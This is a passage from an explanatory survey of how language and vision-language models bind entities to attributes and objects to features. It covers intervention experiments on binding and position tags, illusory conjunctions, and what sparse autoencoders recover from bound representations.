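| Reflexive | Look for the word "pie" | pie |

If the replacement had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

Models need pointers for some questions because their attention only reaches backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can take in information about Tim, so a model asked what Tim loves can search for the food that carries "Tim". The same search fails for "Who loves tea?" because "Tim" comes before "tea" and can't carry information about it. Instead, "tea" stores a pointer to "Tim", which the model can retrieve and follow back to the name. The experiments fit this explanation, as models relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group of words, and more on the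 lexical one when it came last.

The model could also have answered "pie" because the researchers had copied the finished answer from one text to the other. To check, they changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text doesn't mention. The model didn't answer "cod", so the vector must have held a pointer that matched nothing in the first text. Replacing the vector one layer later did produce "cod", because by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

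With 20 groups of words, the positional mechanism controlled the answers at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of those in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the signal for a group's position had become imprecise. The lexical and reflexive signals each still favoured a single group.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairs it took for recall itself to fall halfway to chance. Across 29 open models, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most their test could measure.

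### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* in the list a score:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf 1[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf 1[i=i_R]$$

Here *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R* are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional mechanism's group, so it also adds to nearby groups. Its width *σ* depends on the position and is usually greatest in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds to only one group, by an amount that can vary with that group's position.

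In the four-pair example, suppose the positional term adds 1 to ale, 2 to jam, 1 to pie and 0.1 to tea. If the lexical term adds 1.5 to ale and the reflexive term adds 0.5 to pie, the totals are 2.5 for ale, 2 for jam, 1.5 for pie and 0.1 for tea. A softmax converts these totals into probabilities of 48% for ale and 29% for jam. The largest single contribution is the 2 that the positional term adds to jam, but the most likely answer is ale, which the lexical term favors.

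Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians and their instruments. They then measured how similar its probabilities were to the network's, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap:

| Account of the network | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with an exact rank instead of a blurred one | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
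| Exact rank alone | 0.44 |

The older account does worse than treating every group as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one group and the network often selects another.

The 95% agreement is for probabilities averaged over 150 replacements for each combination of the three groups, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The researchers fitted the weights to this model and task, although they held out some combinations for testing. Within those limits, the result shows that a short formula can describe how the mechanisms compete.

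They also put filler sentences between the groups. The pattern changed little with small amounts of filler, but with about 10,000 tokens the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Newer architectures change the mixture

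All nine models in that study use the same rotary position encoding in every layer, which rotates vectors by an angle that depends on a token's position. Many newer models vary the encoding between layers, and Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, found that these models bind differently. They applied the same test to 22 models on 29 tasks. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in all 13 models with the standard encoding, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share in the other nine. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

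These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small networks with the same size and training settings. One used rotary encoding and full attention throughout. Another limited half of its layers to nearby words, but this alone didn't make the network less positional. The third also removed the position encoding from the layers that could attend to the whole text. This lowered the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14. The accuracy of a probe for a pair's rank fell from 95% to 83%, while that of a probe for the object in the pair stayed at 99%.

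The networks also made different kinds of mistakes. When asked for several values stored under one key, the network without position encoding in those layers scored 81%, and the standard one scored 35%. But when asked to pick one key from four that shared half their words, that network scored 57% and the standard one scored 85%. A network that searches more by content would be expected to do worse on the second test, since similar keys are harder to tell apart that way. Knowing how a model binds can therefore help predict where it will fail, although the controlled evidence comes from one small set of networks.

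### Diverse data and the origin of tags

None of these language models has a component designed for binding, so the mechanisms must come from training. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to find out which conditions produce them.

Li and Webb's main task tested abstract rules, not entities and attributes. The network receives an example such as "cup hat cup", which follows the rule ABA, or "cup hat hat", which follows ABB. It then receives two new words, such as "pen sky", and must complete them by the same rule, with "pen" for ABA or "sky" for ABB. (The real experiment used arbitrary tokens.) Li and Webb estimated a vector for each rule and swapped one for the other at the example's third word. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network then gave the answer that the other rule requires.

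| What they varied in the rule task | Flip rate with low diversity | Flip rate with high diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Vocabulary | 0% (50 words) | Near 100% (500 or more) |
| Rules, with a vocabulary of 100 words | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Words that always filled the same role in training | Near 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) |

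Some of these results are less informative than others. Networks trained on only 200 examples couldn't solve new ones, so their lack of a usable rule vector isn't surprising. For the last row, the researchers measured flips after reversing the words' usual roles. Some of the networks failed this test even without intervention.

With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks solved new examples but had a flip rate of only 5%, so they had apparently found a solution that didn't use the rule vector. With much longer training, their flip rate rose sharply too, so low diversity delayed the mechanism in this case but didn't prevent it.

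Li and Webb then changed parts of the transformer that might help with such rules. One version had separate weights for each position in part of every layer, and another used the same vectors as queries, keys and values. Both had flip rates of 100%. A version that replaced the dot product in attention with a small neural network reached about 90%. Even a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100%.

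A separate experiment tested entity-attribute binding. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the network had to answer "tall". The researchers swapped the vector for "first pair" with the one for "second pair" at the final word and checked whether the answer switched to the other attribute, here "friendly". It switched 100% of the time in both a standard transformer and a multilayer perceptron. The rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five words, but close to 100% with larger ones. It fell to 44% when each word appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute.

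These results weaken Greff and colleagues' 2020 case for building binding into the architecture, but they don't show that a perceptron binds as a language model does. Because the two pairs are in fixed places, a tag for the second pair is hard to distinguish from a record of its position. The swap also changed only the final word, so it doesn't show whether the perceptron attached matching tags to the attributes. Li and Webb leave open how a perceptron implements the mechanism.

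### When the pairs change

In the experiments so far, each pair stays the same throughout the text. In a story or a computer program, objects move and values change, so a model might need to keep an up-to-date record of everything. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such a record. Each of their texts describes the contents of seven boxes and then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model then has to list the contents of one box.

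Linear probes were trained on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama-13B. One set predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, its accuracy stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question asked about, and its accuracy reached nearly 90%. The model seems to gather the information needed for the question instead of keeping a record of all the boxes.

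The low score is weaker evidence than the high one because linear probes can miss binding, as Huang and colleagues found with DINOv2's summary token. A full record might exist in a form that these probes can't decode. However, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reached a similar conclusion through interventions.

Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and the text then swaps their contents. Oh and Demberg found that the rabbit and the sock keep their original tags after the swap, and that when asked about Box R, the model uses the tag of Box S to find the sock.

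Gemma-2-9B still got 89% of the answers right when the outputs of all but 38 of its 672 attention heads were replaced by averages, compared with 100% for the full model. With random sets of 38 heads, it got 34%, about what guessing among three objects would give. The details differed in Llama models, and most of the tests involved only one swap.

Models use a cruder method to handle the removal of an object from a box. Tang and colleagues found that "Remove the jar from Box 2" adds a tag to "jar" that makes the model less likely to name the jar as the content of any box. A probe could also decode the removal from the model's representation of the box's number, but the model didn't seem to use that information. Erasing it didn't bring the jar back into the model's answers, whereas erasing the tag on "jar" did.

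In the standard test, each object is in only one box, so this shortcut gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations, and then tried to repair the failures by erasing the tag. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object, and what share of those failures the repair fixed:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: failed | Fixed | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Fixed |
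|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The repair rates are for the best layer in each case, so they may be somewhat optimistic. The repair worked less well on CodeLlama's failures with the peach, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right. The larger model almost never made that mistake, so its 50% repair rate is based on very few cases.

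### An explanation that depends on the context

This is some of the clearest evidence of fault-finding in the cases so far. The researchers studied the internals of models that weren't designed to be readable, used what they learned to predict errors that the usual test couldn't reveal, and repaired many of those errors.

Feng and Steinhardt found that binding tags worked more reliably in larger models, and suggested that models may become easier to interpret in some ways as they grow. Later work suggests that longer texts pose a separate difficulty. With two pairs, swapping one kind of tag reversed nearly every answer, but with 20 groups, predicting the answers required three mechanisms and a set of fitted weights. The balance between the mechanisms also changed with the position encoding. An explanation that works for one model on short texts may therefore need testing again on longer texts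 or a new architecture.

The method also depends on knowing the pairs in advance. In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the texts or generated them from templates, so they could work out which answer each mechanism would give. In an ordinary document, someone would have to find the entities and attributes and determine which tags match. Researchers have tried to automate this with monitors that decode who does what to whom. But none of the studies in this section tested whether people could use the tags to predict a model's answers, so they don't show whether the tags help people understand the model.

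## Vision-language models that mix up the features of several objects

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Typically, a vision transformer turns the image into patch tokens, and a language model processes them together with the text. Huang and colleagues found with DINOv2 that patch tokens can contain nearly all the information about which features belong together, but a language model still has to use that information correctly.

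Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four leading models of the time (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on tasks that psychologists use to study binding in people. In one task, the model had to report whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model was always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added. The number of objects alone can't explain this drop, because it made no difference with the circles. A model can find the green circle just by detecting green, but to find the green L it has to detect green and L in the same object.

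The models also counted up to five objects accurately, but did much worse with six or more. They did best when every object had a different colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between the representations of similar objects. These errors are less clearly a failure of binding, because exchanging colours or shapes between identical objects would change nothing. The models must have trouble telling the objects apart.

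### Why shared features predict errors

Campbell and colleagues then asked the models to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Errors increased with both the number of objects and the number of feature triplets. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. For example, if a scene contains a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model might combine features from different objects and report a yellow X that isn't there.

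A scene of nine objects contains no triplets if no two objects share a colour or a shape. If the objects cover every combination of three colours and three shapes, each one shares its colour with two others and its shape with another two. Each object therefore forms 2 × 2 = 4 triplets with one object of the same colour and one of the same shape, which makes 9 × 4 = 36 triplets in the scene.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, used both kinds of scene to test the open model Qwen2-VL-7B. The model was given a caption that described all but one of the objects and had to name the one left out. It was right 99% of the time in scenes with no triplets and 89% in scenes with 36. In scenes with 16 objects, it scored 79% when the objects shared few features and 59% when they shared many.

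The superposition catastrophe alone would instead predict more errors when objects share no features. If a model only added up features, three objects with different colours and shapes would allow six pairings, while the green X, green triangle and yellow triangle would allow only two. A better explanation is that the model looks objects up by their features. Looking up "green" finds one object if only one is green, but if two are green it finds both, and the model may combine their features.

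*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model searched for a target, its attention went mainly to other objects that shared a feature with the target, and less to objects that shared none.

Campbell and colleagues also argued that these errors suggest the models reuse the same features for different objects, because a model with a separate unit for each combination, such as "yellow X", wouldn't mix up features in this way. Haputhanthri and colleagues checked this by comparing Qwen2.5-VL's vectors for single coloured letters. If the model reuses features, its vectors for a green T and a green L should be somewhat similar. The measured similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with this prediction and 0.63 with the prediction for a model with a separate unit for each combination. Reusing features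 gives objects a common format, which could make their representations easier to interpret but also makes these errors possible.

### Rushed people and divided pictures

People make similar errors when they can't attend to objects one at a time. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt called these errors illusory conjunctions in 1982. For example, someone who briefly sees a green square and a red circle may report a red square. People can also judge only about four to six objects at a glance, close to the limit that Campbell and colleagues found in the models.

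The comparison with people is limited because Campbell and colleagues took the human results from earlier studies and didn't test people on the same images. They also told the models to describe each object before answering the search and counting questions, which a rushed person has no time to do. The models' errors therefore can't be due only to having to answer in one step.

Dividing the picture into separate images often helps the models. Campbell and colleagues gave them three pairs of objects, either in one image or in three separate ones. The models had to describe the objects, judge whether each pair shared a colour or shape, and solve an analogy by choosing which of two pairs matched the relations in the third.

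| Model and task | One image | Separate images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, listing all features | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-4V, judging relations | 80% | 91% |
| GPT-4V, analogy | 91% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging relations | 92% | 99% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5, listing all features | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5, analogy | 56% | 60% |

GPT-4V's improvement fits the binding explanation, because separate images prevent features of different pairs from mixing. But Gemini listed every feature correctly even with one image and still did little better than guessing on the analogy, so poor binding can't explain most of its failure.

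Huang and colleagues describe a similar result by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who used Raven's matrices, grids of patterns often used in intelligence tests. A model described one cell as "a triangle with an X inside", combining elements of that cell and its neighbour. Cutting the grid into separate images significantly reduced such errors. This is practical for grids, but with an ordinary photograph someone would first have to decide where to cut.

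### Location as a tag

Assouel, Campbell and Webb found that when a vision-language model binds features correctly, it uses each object's location as a tag, which they call a position ID. Like the binding IDs in text, this tag doesn't depend on the object's features. A larger study with the same title, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), divided the process into three steps.

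Suppose an image shows an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the model has to complete "There is an orange triangle and a":

1. ID retrieval heads match "orange triangle" to the image and retrieve the tag for "left".
2. ID selection heads choose the tag of the object that the text hasn't mentioned, here "right".
3. Feature retrieval heads use that tag to find the object's patches and retrieve "purple" and "triangle".

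In Qwen2-VL, these heads are mostly in layers 12–16, 18–19 and 20–27 respectively. To find the selection heads, Assouel and colleagues ran the model on a second image with the two triangles swapped. They then copied the output of individual heads at the last word from this run into the original one. Copying from a selection head should replace the tag "right" with "left", making the model more likely to repeat "orange".

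In the 2025 study, a more direct test changed the tags on the image patches. Attention compares a query with the key of each patch, so the researchers estimated the average difference between the keys at two locations, A and B:

$$D=\text{average}(k_B-k_A),\qquad k_A'=k_A+D,\qquad k_B'=k_B-D.$$

This should swap the two location tags without swapping the objects' features. When asked for the colour of the object at A, the model should give the colour of the object at B. It did so in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations. Because the change produced a specific wrong answer that the researchers had predicted, this is strong evidence that the model causally uses the tags. The same change was far less effective in earlier layers.

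The 2026 study tested seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. In realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, changing the tags through any one of the three sets of heads made each model name the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time. The researchers tried many strengths of change and numbers of heads and reported the best results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

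A location is easier for a person to understand than an arbitrary tag, since they can find it in the image. But the tag can depend on where an object is relative to the others, not just on its coordinates in the image. Assouel and colleagues kept one object at the centre of the image and moved the others, so that the central object was sometimes at the top left of the group and sometimes at the bottom right. In the Qwen models, the tag mainly followed the object's place within the group. The pattern was less clear in the LLaVA models.

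The same heads may also help with counting. Disabling the 250 highest-scoring of the 2,560 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B reduced its counting accuracy to 0%, while disabling the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it close to 70%. However, removing 250 important heads might also damage abilities unrelated to binding.

### When the tags fail

If position IDs bind features, inaccurate position IDs should cause binding errors. Assouel and colleagues found that the models represented locations less accurately when objects shared features. To test whether this inaccuracy caused the errors, they took successful trials with distinct objects and averaged the selection heads' outputs for each location. They then inserted the average for the correct location while the model processed a scene with shared features.

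| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, tags replaced | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

In the 2025 study, a similar replacement in Qwen2-VL-7B closed about half the gap, raising accuracy from 89% to 94% with nine objects and from 59% to 70% with 16.

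Faulty tags therefore seem to cause some of the errors. But the replacement also indicates where the answer is, so it would probably help even if the original tag had been only slightly wrong. The remaining errors could come from the later step of retrieving features or from an imperfect replacement.

The scenes with shared features contained every combination of their colours and shapes, so a wrong answer that used only those colours and shapes would still name an object in the image. The test therefore mostly detects a model choosing the wrong object. It is weaker evidence of whether bad tags make the model report an object that isn't there, such as a yellow X.

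The researchers partly succeeded at finding the fault, because they traced errors to a stage of processing and corrected some of them. But they had to know the right location in advance, so an engineer couldn't use the same correction on a new image.

### Teaching a model to point

One proposed fix, described by Rim Assouel, Pietro Astolfi and colleagues in 2025, trains models like CLIP with object-centric binding. It adds slots to the image encoder and matches them to the objects and relations in a caption. The method aims to match captions to complex scenes more accurately, but better matching wouldn't by itself make the slots' contents easier to interpret.

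Haputhanthri and colleagues studied a different fix, which is to train a model to point at objects one by one by writing their coordinates. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering.

Both versions learned to find a single target among 50 objects. The researchers then tested them on images with more copies of the target, which should make the task easier. Only the pointing version still did well, so the direct version had apparently learned a shortcut. For counting, they trained both versions on images with up to ten objects and tested them on images with 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% at the higher counts, while the pointing version still did well. Pointing also helped with real photographs, but both versions struggled even with counts they had seen in training.

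Besides improving accuracy, pointing produced coordinates that reflect part of the process that produces the answer. In Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point, the centre of attention closely matched the coordinates that the model wrote, especially in layer 19, although nothing in the training directly required this. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates.

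A person can check such a list by marking the points on the image. If the list includes a yellow X, the coordinates give its supposed location. This could make binding errors easier to find, but the study didn't test whether people could use the points to predict or correct wrong answers. The method also needs training examples with a correct list of points, which Haputhanthri and colleagues consider impractical for a broad range of tasks.

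### What the newest models still get wrong

The models Campbell and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones still make mistakes on simple images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested models on 17 visual tasks, some of which required counting objects or regions. GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Each task had only five questions, so the results for individual tasks are imprecise, but the overall gap is very large. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses.

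*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found much higher scores on a different set of easy questions. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions, their average fell to 85.8%. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, achieved by GPT-6.2 Astra according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so these scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary images.

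Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This category includes more than binding errors, and even when a question requires binding, a model can fail it for other reasons. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. To answer it, a model has to connect each wisp of steam to the right mug, but it could also go wrong by missing a mug or some faint steam.

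Another question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. If a model gives the colour of the second letter instead, it may have bound the colour to the wrong letter or miscounted the letters. A colour that appears nowhere in the sign would suggest that the model failed to recognise colours. The 73% figure therefore doesn't show how many binding errors remain.

Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This would make sense if the models reason further about a description that is already wrong, without checking the image again. Campbell and colleagues' method could help determine whether binding is responsible, by testing whether the newest models make more errors when the same number of objects share more features.

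## What sparse autoencoders recover from a bound representation

Researchers found binding tags in language models and location tags in vision-language models by designing texts and images to test ideas they already had. They can use a sparse autoencoder without such an idea. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction will have one meaning. The method has found many readable features, but it may not show how they fit together.

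### From a vector to a short list

For an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes a list of strengths *z*, and the decoder uses it to rebuild the vector:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *z* is called a latent, and it controls how much of one dictionary direction the decoder adds. Training minimises

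$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

where the first term penalises an inaccurate copy and the second penalises every active latent in proportion to its strength. Most latents therefore stay at zero for any given input. "Top-k" versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. To label a latent, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most.

A sparse autoencoder can undo feature superposition. When three features are stored 120 degrees apart in a plane, the encoder's ReLU removes the negative readings, so one active feature correctly gives (1,0,0). Two active features give (0.5,0.5,0), which identifies the right features but at half their strength. No choice of encoder weights gets all the single features and all the pairs exactly right. A search for the smallest strengths that rebuild the two-feature vector would find (1,1,0). *Stop Probing, Start Coding*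 attributes a systematic gap between sparse autoencoders and such searches to the fixed encoder.

### A duck on a capybara

Even a perfect list of features can leave out how they are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that describes a scene by adding a vector for "duck" to one for "capybara". The sum is the same whichever animal is perched on the other, so the network itself has lost the relation. Another network might store the relation in a form that no single latent captures, and the list would still contain only the two animals. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result a "flat dictionary", which reveals little about relations between features.

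The strengths of active latents can contain information that a list of those latents leaves out. Suppose a network gives the animal on top a strength of 0.8 and the one underneath 0.4. Swapping the animals activates the same two latents but reverses their strengths. *Order by Scale* found that a small transformer used relative strength in this way to represent the order of two items. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* then trained sparse autoencoders on such a model. The strength of one latent correlated at 0.81 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. Scaling this latent swapped 50% of all outputs, and 78% of those where it was active. This is causal evidence, though only from a toy model, that a latent can encode order in a way that a record of which latents were active would miss.

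A sparse autoencoder can also learn a single latent for a combination of features. Suppose "red" and "apple" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Two latents, one for each direction, represent a red apple with a total strength of 2. One latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only √2 (about 1.41), so its sparsity penalty is lower. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested this with two pairs of features, like two colours and two shapes. The autoencoders mostly learned combinations, and often did so even when three quarters of the examples contained only one feature.

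A "red apple" latent shows which colour belongs to which fruit but, like any combination code, lacks the common format. The experiment was also unusually favourable to combinations because there were only four. The researchers expected separate features to do better when there are many more combinations, each of them rare.

In ordinary language, the list of active latents may not behave like a set. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) points out that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents and keep those for "shovel". Sufficiently wide autoencoders did roughly this on artificial data. The study then added up to five adjectives to each noun in 200 phrases. The changes in the active latents at the noun's token didn't match how much people would say the object had changed. A missing "shovel" latent is therefore weak evidence that the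 model has stopped representing a shovel.

### Finding the same concept twice

A network could keep track of which animal is on top by transforming one of the vectors before adding them. If *x* describes the animal on top and *y* the one underneath, the network could store

$$z=x+Ay,$$

where *A* is a fixed matrix. (This *z* is the network's own vector, not the autoencoder's list of strengths.) Let duck be (1,0,0,0) and capybara (0,1,0,0), and let *A* move the first two entries to the last two places. The scenes become

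$$\text{duck on capybara: }(1,0,0,1),\qquad \text{capybara on duck: }(0,1,1,0).$$

Across many such scenes, including ones with other animals, the independent parts that recur are "duck on top", "duck underneath", "capybara on top" and "capybara underneath". A sparse autoencoder trained on these scenes should therefore learn two directions for duck, *v* = (1,0,0,0) and *Av* = (0,0,1,0), and two for every other animal. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. With *m* concepts, there would be 2*m* directions for ordered pairs and 3*m* for ordered triples. In a real network, *A* would probably mix all the dimensions, so you couldn't tell from the two directions alone that both represent duck.

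The duplicates let a reader tell the two scenes in this example apart, provided that the labels mention the position as well as the animal. But they work for only one pair at a time. If a scene contains a duck on a capybara and, elsewhere, a capybara on a duck, the vectors for the two pairs add up to (1,1,1,1). A duck on a duck together with a capybara on a capybara gives the same sum, so the superposition catastrophe returns.

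Wattenberg and Viégas predict echo features on theoretical grounds, for an idealised network. They suggest that finding one matrix that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates would be strong evidence for the mechanism. Later results are suggestive, but they don't test for such a matrix. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on sentences where one person gives something to another. For each of 16 names, at least one latent had a very different average activation when the person was the giver than when they were the recipient. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) derives sparse autoencoders from tensor product representations, treating the true features as pairs such as "actor, as subject". Ordinary top-k autoencoders matched these pairs less well than autoencoders trained with labels for them.

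Near-duplicates can also have causes unrelated to binding. In a larger dictionary, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies this splitting and a related fault, absorption, where a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that the sparsity penalty encourages absorption because the penalty is higher when both latents activate. So finding several latents for "duck" wouldn't show that a network uses *x + Ay*.

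### Predicting and steering

Duplicates could mislead someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. The hypothetical example that Wattenberg and Viégas give is a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token to the current one:

$$t_i'=t_i+A\,t_{i-1}.$$

Suppose the direction for toxic content is *v* = (1,0) and its copy is *Av* = (0,1). The first entry then shows whether the current word is toxic, and the second shows whether the previous word was. A researcher trains a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless word such as "the". The vector there is (0,1) after a toxic word and (0,0) otherwise, so the probe learns to use the second entry and classifies all of these prompts correctly.

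Now suppose the model's tendency to write something toxic next is three times the first entry plus the second. When both words are toxic, the vector is (1,1) and the tendency is 4. Removing the probe's direction leaves (1,0), so the probe detects no toxicity, but the tendency is still 3. A change of a given size has the most effect along (3,1), which combines both copies. The best direction for predicting behaviour thus differs from the best one for changing it, which Wattenberg and Viégas call a predict/control discrepancy.

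In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the words that activate a latent can differ from the words it makes the model write. They gave latents from two Gemma 2 models two scores, both based on the words that each latent's direction would promote if it went straight to the output layer. A high input score means that the latent activates on those words, while a high output score means that strengthening the latent makes the model more likely to write them. Few latents scored highly on both. One that activated on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82, but strengthening it had no useful effect before the model began repeating "school". Another, whose direction promoted "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

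Choosing latents by output score improved results on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In Gemma 2 9B, the AxBench score rose from 0.29 with unfiltered latents to 0.55 at layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with AxBench's original results for sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored higher, at about 1.07 for both layers.

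*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested several concepts together, using generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe's performance levelled off only after it used at least ten of them. Good separation on this test didn't make the latents selective for steering. With one standard type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, steering affected the intended concept on average only about a quarter as much as it affected the others combined. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that the latents that best predict a behaviour aren't the best set for steering it, and that adding split features could help.

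These studies establish the discrepancy but not its cause. Echo features might contribute, since changing a concept stored in several directions would take several changes. But Arad and colleagues found high input scores mainly in early layers and high output scores in late ones, which suggests the simpler explanation that some latents detect what is in the text while others help produce the next word.

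### Tags that leave no clear feature

Wattenberg and Viégas also worry that a sparse autoencoder might miss relations altogether. A dictionary direction is worth learning if it recurs across many inputs. Binding tags don't have to recur, because they only need to match or differ within one text. If they were effectively random in each text, the autoencoder would have no stable direction to learn.

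Tensor product representations could also hide relations from a sparse autoencoder, because binding any of 1,000 concepts to any other gives up to a million possible products, each with its own direction. The autoencoder's dictionary might learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but not "inspiring architecture", if that combination is too rare in the training data. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that such methods systematically miss "dark matter", and describe their arguments as conjectural.

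Later evidence makes the first case look less hopeless. Dai and colleagues found that the vectors for bound pairs also encode the pairs' order in the list, so at least part of a tag can have a stable meaning, such as "second pair", that an autoencoder could in principle learn. Wattenberg and Viégas also suggest training an autoencoder on the differences between tokens, where relations might be easier to find.

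### A small transformer with known bindings

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested sparse autoencoders on a network whose binding mechanism the researchers had worked out. They trained a transformer with two attention layers to answer questions about lists of five to eight facts. A simplified example is the list "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob lives-in London" followed by the question "lives-in Alice?" The network learned to answer every question correctly.

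A project member's write-up, *Investigating Relational Composition*, describes the mechanism:

1. At the comma after each fact, one head in the first layer writes an address that identifies the entity and the relation, here "Alice" and "lives-in".
2. Another head writes the answer, "Paris", at the same comma.
3. The second layer compares the question with every address and retrieves the answer stored with the matching one.

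Linear probes decoded the full address with 100% accuracy. The address was also almost exactly a sum of separate parts,

$$\text{address}(e,r)\approx\mu+u_e+v_r,$$

with one vector for the entity, one for the relation and a shared average. This formula explained 99.8% of the variance across 1,000 combinations.

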